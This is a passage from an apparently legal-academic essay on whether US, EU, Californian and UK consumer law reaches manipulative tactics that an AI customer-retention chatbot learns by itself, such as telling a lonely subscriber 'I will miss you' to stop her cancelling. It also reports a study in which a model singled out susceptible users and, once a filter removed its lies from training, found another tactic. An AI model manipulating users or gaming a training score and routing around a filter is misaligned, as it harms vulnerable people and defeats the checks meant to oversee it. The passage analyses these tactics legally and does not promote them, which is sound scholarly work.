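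In such a case the Commission must first obtain a final order in its own administrative proceedings, and then convince a court that a reasonable person "would have known under the circumstances" that the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent". The test is objective, so it can be met even if nobody at the company knew the practice was dishonest. In *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993), a court ordered refunds from a company that had sold heat detectors as life-saving devices, although they often gave too little warning of a fire. The court thought that a reasonable person with the company's evidence would have known this was dishonest.

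It is hard to know how a court would apply this test to a tactic that nobody at the company had seen. If the court imagines a reasonable person reading the assistant's conversations, that person would recognise that it is dishonest to claim falsely that the subscriber's discount is about to expire. But "under the circumstances" could also refer to the company's position, and a reasonable person in that position might not have read the conversations. The company would then owe refunds only if a reasonable person would have read them, which makes the test resemble negligence.

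Section 19 is much easier to use if the company has broken a specific consumer protection rule, because the FTC can then seek refunds without proving that the company's conduct was dishonest. Congress extended the same treatment to some statutes, including the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). ROSCA requires a company that sells automatically renewing subscriptions online, whatever its intent, to disclose the terms clearly before it takes billing information, obtain the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

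Civil penalties are different because they go to the government and are meant to punish and deter. A company pays a penalty for breaking a rule or ROSCA only if it had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, so the total can be large for a company with millions of customers. Because knowledge can be "fairly implied," a company can't escape a penalty simply by denying that it knew. But a court still needs circumstances from which to infer knowledge, and a company's failure to test its chatbot well may not be enough.

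A company already under an FTC order can owe penalties for violating it, even if the company didn't know it was doing so. The first manipulative tactic an AI system learns might therefore lead only to an order, but the next might lead to large penalties if the order covered the general kind of conduct and not just the particular sentence the system used.

Courts also ask what individual managers knew. Under *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), a case about misleading holiday offers, a court can forbid a manager to continue a deceptive practice if the manager took part in it or had authority to control it. To make the manager pay, the FTC must also show that the manager knew of the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to whether the statements were true, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. The FTC does not have to prove that the manager intended to defraud anyone.

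The FTC sued Amazon under these rules in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and had made cancelling difficult. According to the complaint, customers had to get through four pages to cancel, and Amazon employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The FTC also sued several executives. Shortly before the trial, a judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms of Prime. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The total included $1.5 billion for refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty. The settlement also covered two of the executives.

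The FTC could seek the refunds without showing that Amazon knew anything, but it had to show knowledge for the penalty. Its evidence of knowledge included internal documents in which employees called unwanted subscriptions an "unspoken cancer". If an automated testing system had instead arrived at the same pages by trying thousands of versions, and nobody had discussed them, customers would have lost just as much and the FTC could still have sought refunds under ROSCA. The penalty would have been much harder to justify, at least until customers began to complain.

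### The FTC's proposal on steering AI outputs

The FTC usually brings AI cases over what companies claim their products can do. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" under the Trump administration, in which the FTC brings fewer cases about the actual capabilities of AI products but still pursues false claims about them. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory of deception that would also cover how companies train their systems.

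The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) responds to President Trump's order to explain how Section 5 affects state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The Commission's main target is Colorado's AI law, which it thinks pushes developers to distort answers to avoid discriminatory outcomes. The FTC's announcement (2026) invited comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", but the legal theory is general enough to cover commercial ends as well.

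According to the Commission, AI companies represent, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers believe this, and the Commission cites a figure that they accept outputs without fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Under this theory, a company that steers its system towards an objective that users neither requested nor would reasonably expect is likely to mislead them. The company can avoid this by disclosing the objective, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

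The Commission says a company's motives for deceiving people are irrelevant, whether it wanted to promote an ideology, calm public criticism or obey a state law. But the Commission excludes hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce because of technical limits, unless a company misrepresents how often they occur. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* concludes that the Commission is concerned with deliberate design choices. The issue, in wording quoted in ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), is whether a company designed a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective".

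So the Commission disregards why a company steered its system, but it seems to care whether the company meant to steer it. Section 5 normally doesn't require that intent, so Kraft would have lost even if it had misjudged what its advertisements implied.

It isn't clear how this applies to the retention assistant. The company deliberately chose the objective of keeping people subscribed, but not the tactic of playing on loneliness. If "steering" means choosing the objective, the assistant counts as deceptive. If it refers to the particular worse output, nobody intended that output, and the company can argue that the behaviour was an unwanted side effect of an imperfect technology, like a hallucination.

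The comparison with hallucinations is weak, though. A model that invents a court case has failed to do what its developer trained it to do, and a better model would invent fewer. When the assistant tells a lonely subscriber that it will miss her, it is doing what the score rewarded, and a more capable assistant might do it more effectively. The subscriber's loss comes from the objective, which the company chose and could have changed. The assistant's behavior is therefore better classed as steering.

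The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a harder case. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a sign of what users wanted, and the ratings turned out to be a poor guide. Unlike a company that obstructs subscribers who are trying to leave, OpenAI wasn't pursuing an objective opposed to its users'. One could fairly call this a technical failure to measure the right thing, but one could also say that OpenAI chose to train on approval when users expected honesty. The Commission's distinction gives no basis for preferring either description.

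ZwillGen, a law firm, argues that a language model's technical limits can't be distinguished from its developer's design choices. Engineers shape every output of a model, so there is no neutral baseline from which a company departs when it steers. How often a model hallucinates depends partly on when its developer decides it should guess rather than admit uncertainty. Models also tend to drift towards flattery, and a developer who corrects this is steering too. ZwillGen is right that the two categories overlap. But for many commercial systems, one can still ask whether the developer rewarded something that conflicts with what the user is trying to do, and answering that doesn't require a neutral baseline.

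Sayyed's objections concern the law of deception. He thinks the FTC has assumed that consumers take a particular message from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", when it should have evidence from surveys or tests. The 90% figure may show that people rely on AI, but it does not show what they believe about how companies trained it. This objection is particularly strong for the retention assistant. A subscriber who asks to cancel and gets the seller's chatbot probably expects a sales pitch. She may well not expect the pitch to adapt to her loneliness, but the FTC would have to prove that.

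He also objects that the Commission applies its principle selectively. It would exempt refusals on grounds such as cybersecurity, although these can also frustrate a user's request. Most of its examples of wrongful steering have a left-wing slant. He recommends expanding the exception for technical limits to protect ordinary training for several objectives at once, as long as the training is consistent with the company's disclosures. Without that condition, the exception could cover many retention assistants, since almost every commercial chatbot balances the customer's wishes against the seller's.

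Other critics say less about intent. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the First Amendment protects how AI companies train their models and what the models produce, and notes that providers already warn that answers may be wrong. But users would not learn from a general warning about errors that a chatbot's objective is to stop them from leaving. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, rejects the suggestion that complying with state AI laws can be deceptive, and thinks failing to comply is more likely to be deceptive.

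The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after the comment period closed. Even a final version would only state how the Commission reads Section 5, and courts would still interpret the section themselves. In the meantime, the Commission can bring cases under the existing tests. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has been sceptical of cases based on how others might misuse an AI tool, but in September 2026 he rejected the idea that companies can avoid liability by blaming their AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. The analogy works well when a company gives an instruction, but less well when an assistant uses a tactic that nobody told it to use.

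### Diligence and undue influence in the European Union

The main EU law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers what traders do before, during and after a sale, including how they respond when a customer wants to cancel. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, including telling consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if they don't buy. A chatbot that learned to plead for its job might break this rule regardless of what effect the plea had or who thought of it.

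Practices outside the list can be unfair because they are misleading or aggressive. A general prohibition also covers practices that are neither, if they are contrary to "professional diligence" and materially distort, or are likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Professional diligence is the skill and care that one may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. Material distortion means appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice about a purchase or contract that they would not otherwise have made.

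The diligence requirement resembles negligence. For the assistant's maker, the questions would include whether a careful company would have trained a chatbot on a 30-day retention score and whether it would have read the conversations afterwards. A company that tested for manipulation and monitored the results could argue that it had been diligent even though it missed some manipulation. That argument would not help if the practice was misleading, because the Court of Justice of the European Union does not require a separate breach of diligence for misleading practices.

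In *CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11), decided in 2013, the EU Court of Justice held that a seller's false claim can be a misleading practice even if the seller took all the care that diligence required. An Austrian travel agency had told customers that it alone could offer rooms at certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had guaranteed this by contract, but they broke their contracts and gave rooms to a competitor without the agency's knowledge.

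The Court directly addressed intention in *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13), decided in 2015. A Hungarian cable customer wanted to switch providers without paying two at once, so he asked UPC when the period covered by his latest bill ended. UPC gave him a date in February 2011, but the correct date was in January. He cancelled as of the February date, and UPC then demanded 5,243 forints, about €18, for the extra weeks. The Hungarian consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints. UPC argued that one clerical mistake affecting one customer could not be an unfair commercial practice.

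The Court disagreed. It held that giving a consumer wrong information of this kind is a misleading practice even if the trader does it only once and unintentionally. It also did not matter that the customer could have found out the right date himself. The Court relied partly on Article 11 of the Directive, which requires that national courts or authorities be able to stop unfair practices without proof of intention or negligence. It added that national courts can consider the trader's intent when setting a proportionate penalty. In EU law, as in US law, the trader's state of mind therefore matters more to the penalty than to the violation.

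This is a strong precedent against a company that blames its software for false statements. If a single clerical error is enough, a chatbot giving the wrong date in a single conversation should be enough too. But UPC's error was factual, and the most worrying things the retention assistant might learn to write need not be false.

For those, the law on aggressive practices is more important. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to, and so leads to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over consumers to apply pressure, even without any threat of force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. In *Orange Polska* (C-628/17), a 2019 case about contracts that customers signed while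 a courier waited, the Court described undue influence as pressure, not necessarily unlawful, that actively forces the consumer's will.

The definition does not require intent, although the word "exploiting" might suggest it. But one factor that courts consider when they assess pressure does refer to the trader's state of mind. It is the exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance so grave that it impairs the consumer's judgement, "of which the trader is aware". This easily covers exploiting a customer's bereavement after she has told an employee about the death. If she tells a chatbot instead, the question is whether the company is aware of what only its software has processed. Other factors, such as the timing and persistence of the pressure and any disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract, do not depend on awareness.

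### Trivago's ranking algorithm

An Australian court has already dealt with a system that had a different objective from the one its customers expected. In television advertisements between 2013 and 2018, the hotel price comparison website Trivago told Australians that it would help them find the best price for a room. When someone looked up a hotel, Trivago showed offers from several booking sites and displayed one offer far more prominently than the others.

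The algorithm that chose that offer took account of its price and of how much the booking site would pay Trivago when a user clicked. If the site would pay less than a minimum amount, Trivago kept its offer out of the top position, however cheap it was. In the data before the court, the most prominent offer was more expensive than another available offer in 66.8% of listings. Trivago also made offers look like bargains by comparing the price of a standard room with that of a luxury room at the same hotel.

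The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued under the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits conduct that is misleading or likely to mislead, whatever the business intended. Trivago argued that the top offer might have other attractive features. After hearing expert evidence about how the algorithm worked, the Federal Court ruled against Trivago in January 2020. Trivago lost its appeal later that year, and in 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. Trivago had admitted that, between late 2016 and September 2019, it earned about A$58 million from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, and that consumers overpaid by about A$38 million as a result.

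The court compared what Trivago had told the public with what the algorithm did, so it did not need to identify anyone who had decided to show a particular traveller an overpriced room. The percentage of listings with a cheaper alternative was strong evidence of the difference. The same method would work for an algorithm that had learned to favour expensive rooms because they brought in more revenue. Such a case would also fit the FTC's theory about undisclosed objectives, and Trivago's specific promise about price would be a much firmer basis for it than a slogan about a thinking partner.

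But the case depends on that promise. If Trivago had advertised only that it listed hotels, the regulator would have had a harder case. The retention assistant's maker has promised subscribers very little about what the chatbot is for. Trivago's algorithm also did not learn its conflict of interest by itself, because people at the company wrote the advertisements and chose to give weight to the payments.

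### The retention assistant under both laws

In the United States, the FTC would have a reasonable deception case over "I will miss you". The sentence is a representation, and the company's retention figures suggest that it affects what people do. The company would reply that no reasonable person thinks a chatbot has feelings. But the FTC judges sales practices aimed at a particular group by their effect on a reasonable member of that group, and a lonely person who has talked to the assistant for months might take the sentence more seriously. It is unsettled whether a company "aims" at a group when its training process selected that group, but it would be strange if the company could rely on the scepticism of customers who never saw the message.

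If the assistant only asks the subscriber what she will do with her evenings, it makes no false statement. The FTC could still argue that the company concealed the assistant's objective, or that the tactic is unfair, since small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. Suppose 10,000 lonely subscribers try to cancel in a year and the tactic raises the share who stay from 30% to 40%. If the extra 1,000 people each pay for four more months at $15, together they lose $60,000 on a service they had decided to give up.

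The company would have a serious argument that each subscriber could have avoided the loss by insisting on cancelling. But the Commission's 1980 statement on unfairness lists undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers" among the practices that can prevent people from making their own decisions, and gives the example of selling fraudulent cures to people seriously ill with cancer. Loneliness is a milder vulnerability, and a court might well find that lonely subscribers could still protect themselves.

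If the FTC proves a violation, what it can obtain depends on when the company found out about the tactic. The table compares the FTC's options before anyone at the company knew with its options after a manager has read the daughter's complaint letter and decided to leave the tactic in place.

| Remedy | Before anyone knew | After the manager's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | Yes | Yes |
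| Refunds under Section 5 alone | Uncertain, since a court must decide what a reasonable person would have known | Likely if the messages were false, less so if they were only manipulative |
| Refunds under ROSCA | Yes, if the chatbot kept cancelling from being simple | Yes, on the same condition |
| Civil penalty under ROSCA | Unlikely, unless the circumstances imply knowledge | Likely, on the same condition |
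| Payment by the manager | Unlikely | Possible, if the manager had authority over the assistant and the messages were deceptive |

ROSCA is therefore the FTC's best way to obtain money for conduct that nobody noticed, but only if the assistant got in the way of cancelling. A chatbot that makes one emotional appeal and then cancels the subscription may comply with the law, but one that keeps replying until the subscriber gives up probably does not.

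Under the EU Directive, the assistant's sentence "I will miss you" may be misleading because it presents a commercial attempt to keep a paying customer as personal affection. The Directive specifically prohibits misleading consumers about "the motives for the commercial practice", a rule with no exact equivalent in the American test. After *UPC Magyarország*, the company could not defend itself by saying that it didn't intend to mislead. A regulator would still have to show that the average consumer is likely to be misled, but the Court's view of that consumer has become somewhat more realistic. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), a 2024 case about an Italian lender that sold insurance along with loans, the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions.

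The question about her evenings would have to count as undue influence or fall under the general prohibition. The company has some power over the subscriber because it controls the cancellation process and holds what she has confided to its chatbot. It also applies pressure while she is trying to leave. A national court could reasonably call this aggressive. Under the general prohibition, the regulator would also have to show a lack of diligence, which should not be difficult if nobody at the company had read any conversations.

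The outcome would depend largely on whose reaction the court considered. Most people would find the question odd and cancel anyway. The Directive allows a court to consider the average member of a vulnerable group instead, if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee" this. It mentions people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, so a court would have to decide whether loneliness is close enough. The company would say that it foresaw nothing, but it is harder to argue that it could not have foreseen this after the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to single out the 2% of users who were susceptible.

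## Can an interface be a dark pattern if nobody designed it to trick people?

Companies were testing ways to keep customers long before they had chatbots. On websites, they usually run A/B tests, which compare versions of a page, and keep the version that performs better with visitors. Companies probably adopted many of the interfaces that regulators call dark patterns this way. The term suggests a designer who set out to trick people, but legislators who wrote rules against dark patterns had to decide how to treat interfaces that nobody designed for that purpose.

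Credit Karma, an American company, gives people free credit scores and earns money when they take up offers of cards and loans. It tested telling people that they were "pre-approved" for an offer against telling them that their odds of approval were "excellent". The law firm Venable (2022) reports that more people clicked on "pre-approved". But they still had to apply, and lenders refused about a third of them.

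Such a test can select a misleading phrase. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people see each version, and 500 click on "excellent" while 650 click on "pre-approved". The test measures only clicks, so "pre-approved" wins by 30%, whatever the reason the extra 150 people clicked. If they clicked because they thought a lender had already approved them, the phrase won because it was misleading, and it would have won even if everyone at the company had believed it was accurate.

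The FTC announced a settlement with Credit Karma in September 2022. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC enters into consent order with Credit Karma* (2022), the FTC alleged that the company knew from its tests that "pre-approved" gave people "false certainty". Clicks alone can't show that, since people might click more on a phrase because they find it clearer. But a firm that also knows how many of the people who then apply are turned down by lenders has most of the information it needs to see the problem. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million for consumers and to stop making false claims about approval, though its chief legal officer objected to the FTC's decision.

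The FTC was not quite consistent about intent. In its complaint, it said dark patterns arise when companies design interfaces, "including with the aid of A/B testing, to trick consumers", which suggests a purpose. But in a passage quoted by Investanos, a finance website, the FTC described them as interfaces that can impair choice "intentionally or unintentionally". The second description fits the law better, because deception under Section 5 doesn't require intent. It also fits A/B testing better, because the person who runs the test may have no view about why one version performs better.

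FTC staff published their report on dark patterns two weeks after the settlement. They advised companies to check whether customers understand what they are agreeing to, as well as how many of them click or buy, and to fix any design that creates false beliefs. The advice isn't binding, but a company that followed it would have measured refusals as well as clicks. The Credit Karma order requires the company to preserve its A/B tests, surveys, session recordings and other research on users, as *Credit Karma Pre-Approved Offers Not What You Think They Were* explains. That should make it easier to prove what the company knew in any later case.

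Credit Karma's staff presumably wrote both phrases, so someone could have noticed the problem with "pre-approved" before the test began. The maker of the retention assistant doesn't have that chance, because its software writes the variants itself. If the rule depended on what the designer had in mind, there would be very little to examine in the assistant's case.

### California's rule on effects and ignorance

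California's privacy statute defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", decision-making or choice. Under section 7004(c) of the state's regulation, which Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* reproduces, an interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing choice. The word "designed" therefore does not require anyone to have planned that effect. The business's intent is "not determinative", but it is "a factor to be considered".

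Under the regulation, an interface may still be a dark pattern if the business did not mean to impair anyone's choice but knows that the interface does so and does not fix it. A business's deliberate ignorance of what its interface does may also count against it.

Both provisions apply readily to learned conduct. Once the manager has read the daughter's letter, the company knows of the effect, and keeping the tactic counts against it whatever the manager's reasons. Deliberate ignorance is harder to establish. A company that suspects its chatbot is manipulating people and tells staff not to read the conversations is deliberately ignorant, but one that never thought of reading them is only careless. Since intent is only one factor, a regulator could still find a dark pattern in the careless company's interface from the effect alone, although the lack of intent would count in the company's favour.

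Regulators can also check for dark patterns by looking at the screen, without arguing about effects. The regulation lists design principles, and a method that violates them may count as a dark pattern. For instance, opting out of the sale of personal data must not take more steps than opting back in, and a choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" is unfair because it gives users no way to refuse.

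In 2025, California's privacy agency applied the principle about equal steps to Honda, whose website let visitors accept advertising cookies in one step but required two to refuse them. Honda paid $632,500 for this and other violations. The clothing company Todd Snyder paid $345,178 in another case that year, partly because its opt-out tool had been broken for 40 days. Todd Snyder had relied on an outside supplier's software, but the agency said the company would have known about the fault if it had been monitoring its own website. The tool was broken rather than manipulative, but a company that blames its chatbot's training for the chatbot's behavior could expect the same answer.

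Under the statute, consent that a business obtains through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent, so a business that relies on it to sell data is treated as if it had never asked. The statute also allows fines. As in general consumer law, intent affects the penalty, and fines are about three times as high for intentional violations.

Section 7004 covers privacy requests and consent to the use of data, but not cancellations. It doesn't apply if our subscriber asks only to stop paying, but it does if she also asks the company to delete what she has told the chatbot, and the chatbot replies that it would hate to forget her. California has a separate law on automatic renewals that covers cancellations. That law leaves the chatbot free to plead with her to stay, but since July 2025, a company that makes an online retention offer to a customer who is trying to leave has had to display a prominent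 button that lets her cancel at the same time.

### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries, gives intent an even smaller role. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67, in the preamble, describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair that ability "either on purpose or in effect". Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one leaves a company little room to defend itself by arguing that it meant no harm.

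Article 25 is narrow. It applies only to online platforms, which are services that store information for their users and make it available to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A company that streams its own films or sells its own software isn't an online platform. Small platforms are exempt too. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers, which excludes most attempts to sell people things. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project in Amsterdam, adds that the Act's dark-pattern rules give consumers no concrete rights they can use against a platform.

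The most important decision under Article 25 so far is against X, formerly Twitter. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, the first fine under that law. The breach of Article 25 concerned the blue tick. Twitter had once used it to mark accounts whose owners it had checked, but X sold it to anyone and still presented the buyers' accounts as verified. The Commission objected that X did not meaningfully check who was behind these accounts, which made it hard for users to judge which accounts were authentic. The other two breaches concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in 2026.

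The Commission could compare what the tick appeared to mean with what X actually did, much as the Australian court compared Trivago's advertisements with its algorithm. It did not need to prove that X wanted anyone to trust an impostor. But people at X had chosen to sell the tick, so the case doesn't show how Article 25 applies when software generates the design. The users misled by the tick were deciding whom to believe rather than what to buy, which may be why the exclusion for commercial practices did not prevent the Commission from applying Article 25.

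In October 2025 the Commission also took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns by adding unnecessary steps to their procedures for reporting illegal content. Like the Honda case, that view depends on obstacles that an official can count.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would extend the prohibition to ordinary sellers. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, move its main rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter on digital markets. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions and may change the text. The Commission's version would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

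Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording comes from Article 25 but that the new rule would cover every trader with an online interface. Neither wording mentions the trader's intent, but Article 25 refers to interfaces that deceive or manipulate, while Article 10 would require only that they be likely to do so.

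| Rule | Whose interfaces it covers | Role of intent |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 7004(c) | Businesses handling privacy requests and consent | A factor, but not decisive |
| Article 25 of the Digital Services Act | Online platforms, except small ones | Not required, since effect is enough under recital 67 |
| Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act | Any trader dealing with consumers online | Not part of the test |

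The proposal would also add ten dark patterns to the list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, bringing it to 62 entries, according to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These patterns include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, a draft that leaked a few days earlier also listed making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up.

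A blacklist of patterns is a powerful tool against conduct that an AI system learned by itself, because a regulator has to prove neither intent nor effect. The Commission could add new patterns through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, without waiting for a new law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this power will probably be disputed, because under the EU treaties only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law.

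The Commission can't currently enforce consumer law directly, but it would be able to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect consumers across the EU. In cross-border cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries concerned.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out a smaller change. The proposal makes explicit that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that an unfair practice distorts. If a companion app like those De Freitas and colleagues studied responds to a goodbye with a plea to stay, it might gain only a few more messages and no money, but under this definition it could still have distorted a decision that consumer law protects.

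### Is a conversation an interface?

The words "design, organise or operate" in Article 25 describe what companies do with pages, menus and buttons, which stay much the same from one visitor to the next. But the retention assistant writes a new reply for each person. Its maker could argue that it designed a text box and a training score, and that a sentence about missing somebody is only text that once appeared in the box.

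This argument is weak. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, so a chatbot is an interface if the Digital Fairness Act uses the term in the same sense. The new blacklist also treats words as part of an interface, since it covers how a trader presents the refusal of an offer. It would be odd if a guilt-inducing sentence counted when it was printed on a button but not when a chatbot produced it. Even if no one designed the sentence, the company operates the software that sends it. "Operating" is therefore the most important of the verbs for learned conduct, because a company continues to operate its software whether or not it understands the results.

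It is less clear whether an interface must be likely to manipulate its users as a whole or only those who receive the tactic. With an ordinary web page, a regulator can take a screenshot and ask how consumers would react to it. But the assistant shows its worst behaviour to very few users, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. Judged across all its users, such an interface is unlikely to manipulate any given person, and it might look better than an honest but clumsy competitor. A court should instead ask how the interface is likely to affect the people who receive the tactic, because otherwise a company would face less legal risk the more precisely its software picked its victims.

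Article 26 of the proposal deals with AI more directly but doesn't settle this question. It covers software that can make contracts for consumers, such as an agent that reorders household supplies. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the recitals confirm that this includes AI systems under human oversight. If the agent's provider gets paid for suggesting a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. The retention assistant's conflict is at least as great, but Article 26 seems not to apply because the assistant argues with the subscriber on the seller's behalf and doesn't make contracts for her.

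Article 17, on addictive design, comes closer. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, writes that it treats certain AI interactions, along with autoplay and endless scrolling, as features that can encourage compulsive use. Punto Informatico reports that the leaked draft had specific provisions on chatbots, particularly those that simulate personal relationships. But Article 17 mainly requires companies to let consumers switch such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but decided against it, partly out of concern for business models. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that companies will cite the switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation, and wants the final text to rule this out. The switch would be a particularly poor remedy for a lonely subscriber, who would have to recognise the tactic first.

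The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority takes a simpler approach. Under guidance it published in March 2026, consumer law applies to what AI agents do in the same way as to what people do, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). It therefore makes no difference whether a conversation is an interface. Businesses should monitor their agents regularly and act quickly if one may be breaking the law, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026) reports that a paper the authority published the same day as the guidance also lists dark patterns that optimise engagement among the risks of such agents.

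Familiar dark patterns could easily take new forms in conversation. CMS's *AI shopping agents* gives the hypothetical example of an agent telling a shopper that 78,000 other people "with your criteria" have seen a product and only three are left. This is an old scarcity claim with personal data added. An optimiser that could make such claims would not need anyone to suggest the tactic.

### Is the category too vague?

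A company might object that it can't tell from these rules what it may do. Every page has to show its options in some order, size and colour, and any arrangement will affect what some people choose. If intent is irrelevant, designers can't protect themselves by acting in good faith. They have to predict whether a court will think that a large green button "impairs autonomy", when even philosophers who study manipulation disagree about much simpler cases.

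This is partly right. Article 25 doesn't define "manipulate", and the words meant to limit these rules, such as "substantially" and "materially", leave a lot to judgement. Enforcement so far has hardly tested the difficult question of whether a true statement, made openly to someone who could leave at any time, can manipulate her. Credit Karma and X made claims that the authorities considered false, while the cases against Honda and Meta involved extra steps.

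In the public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, Apple, Google, TikTok and others made a different complaint, that existing EU law already deals with these harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* accepts that this is partly true. Domínguez de Olazábal also accepts this, but replies that dark patterns have spread anyway because regulators have had to prove unfairness through complicated legal assessments. She therefore welcomes the blacklist as a set of clear boundaries.

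A list answers the objection about vagueness, at least for human designers, who can read it and avoid what is on it. It works less well against a system that learns its tactics through training. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant that found another tactic once a filter had removed its lies from the training data. A company that penalised its chatbot for every listed pattern might likewise end up with a chatbot that used an unlisted one, and training can produce this result much faster than the Commission can adopt a delegated act. A regulator would therefore need the general prohibition, despite its vagueness, to cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet.

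Its vagueness is also less of a problem for companies that train software on their customers' behaviour than for other companies. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative patterns follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If that is right, a company that rewards software for keeping customers has been warned what kind of pattern to look for, even if it can't know which sentence the software will find. It also has records of the conversations and their results. A small shop that copies a cookie banner from a template has neither the warning nor the data, so a regulator ought to treat it more gently.

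### When the subscriber asks to leave

The current dark-pattern rules would do little to protect our subscriber in the EU. Article 25 does not apply because the company sells a subscription and isn't an online platform, so a regulator would have to rely on the general tests of unfair practice. If the Digital Fairness Act became law as proposed, the result would depend on how persistent the assistant was.

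Suppose the customer asks to cancel, the chatbot says it will miss her, and she repeats her request. If it then brings up her evenings, and after that the films they have discussed, it is repeatedly pressing her to reverse a decision, which the blacklist would forbid. The company could not defend itself by saying that the chatbot had learned this by itself, or that most customers are unmoved. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the proposal would also make digital subscriptions easier to cancel and guarantee access to human customer service. Article 29 would prohibit any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, so the company could not provide an easy way to cancel and then let its chatbot steer people away from it.

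A single well-aimed question would be harder for the regulator to challenge. If the assistant asks the customer once what she will do with her evenings and then cancels as requested, it has probably not exerted repeated pressure, and she has faced no real obstacle. The regulator would have to show under Article 10 that the question was likely to manipulate consumers or distort their decisions. The company's retention figures might help show this, but its lawyers would ask how the average consumer would react.

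The proposal could help her by adding to the definition of vulnerable consumers any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A court would then no longer have to treat loneliness as a kind of infirmity, but the loneliness would have to be severe. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, while living alone and finding the evenings long might not. But training the assistant will reinforce the question wherever it improves the score, including with people who are only slightly lonely.

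## Must a trader intend to manipulate the market?

A regulator can usually see what is wrong with a false scarcity claim or an endless cancellation procedure by looking at it. But an order to buy shares shows only a quantity and perhaps a price limit, not the buyer's reasons. Any large buy order tends to raise the price, because the buyer uses up the cheapest offers and then has to pay more for the rest.

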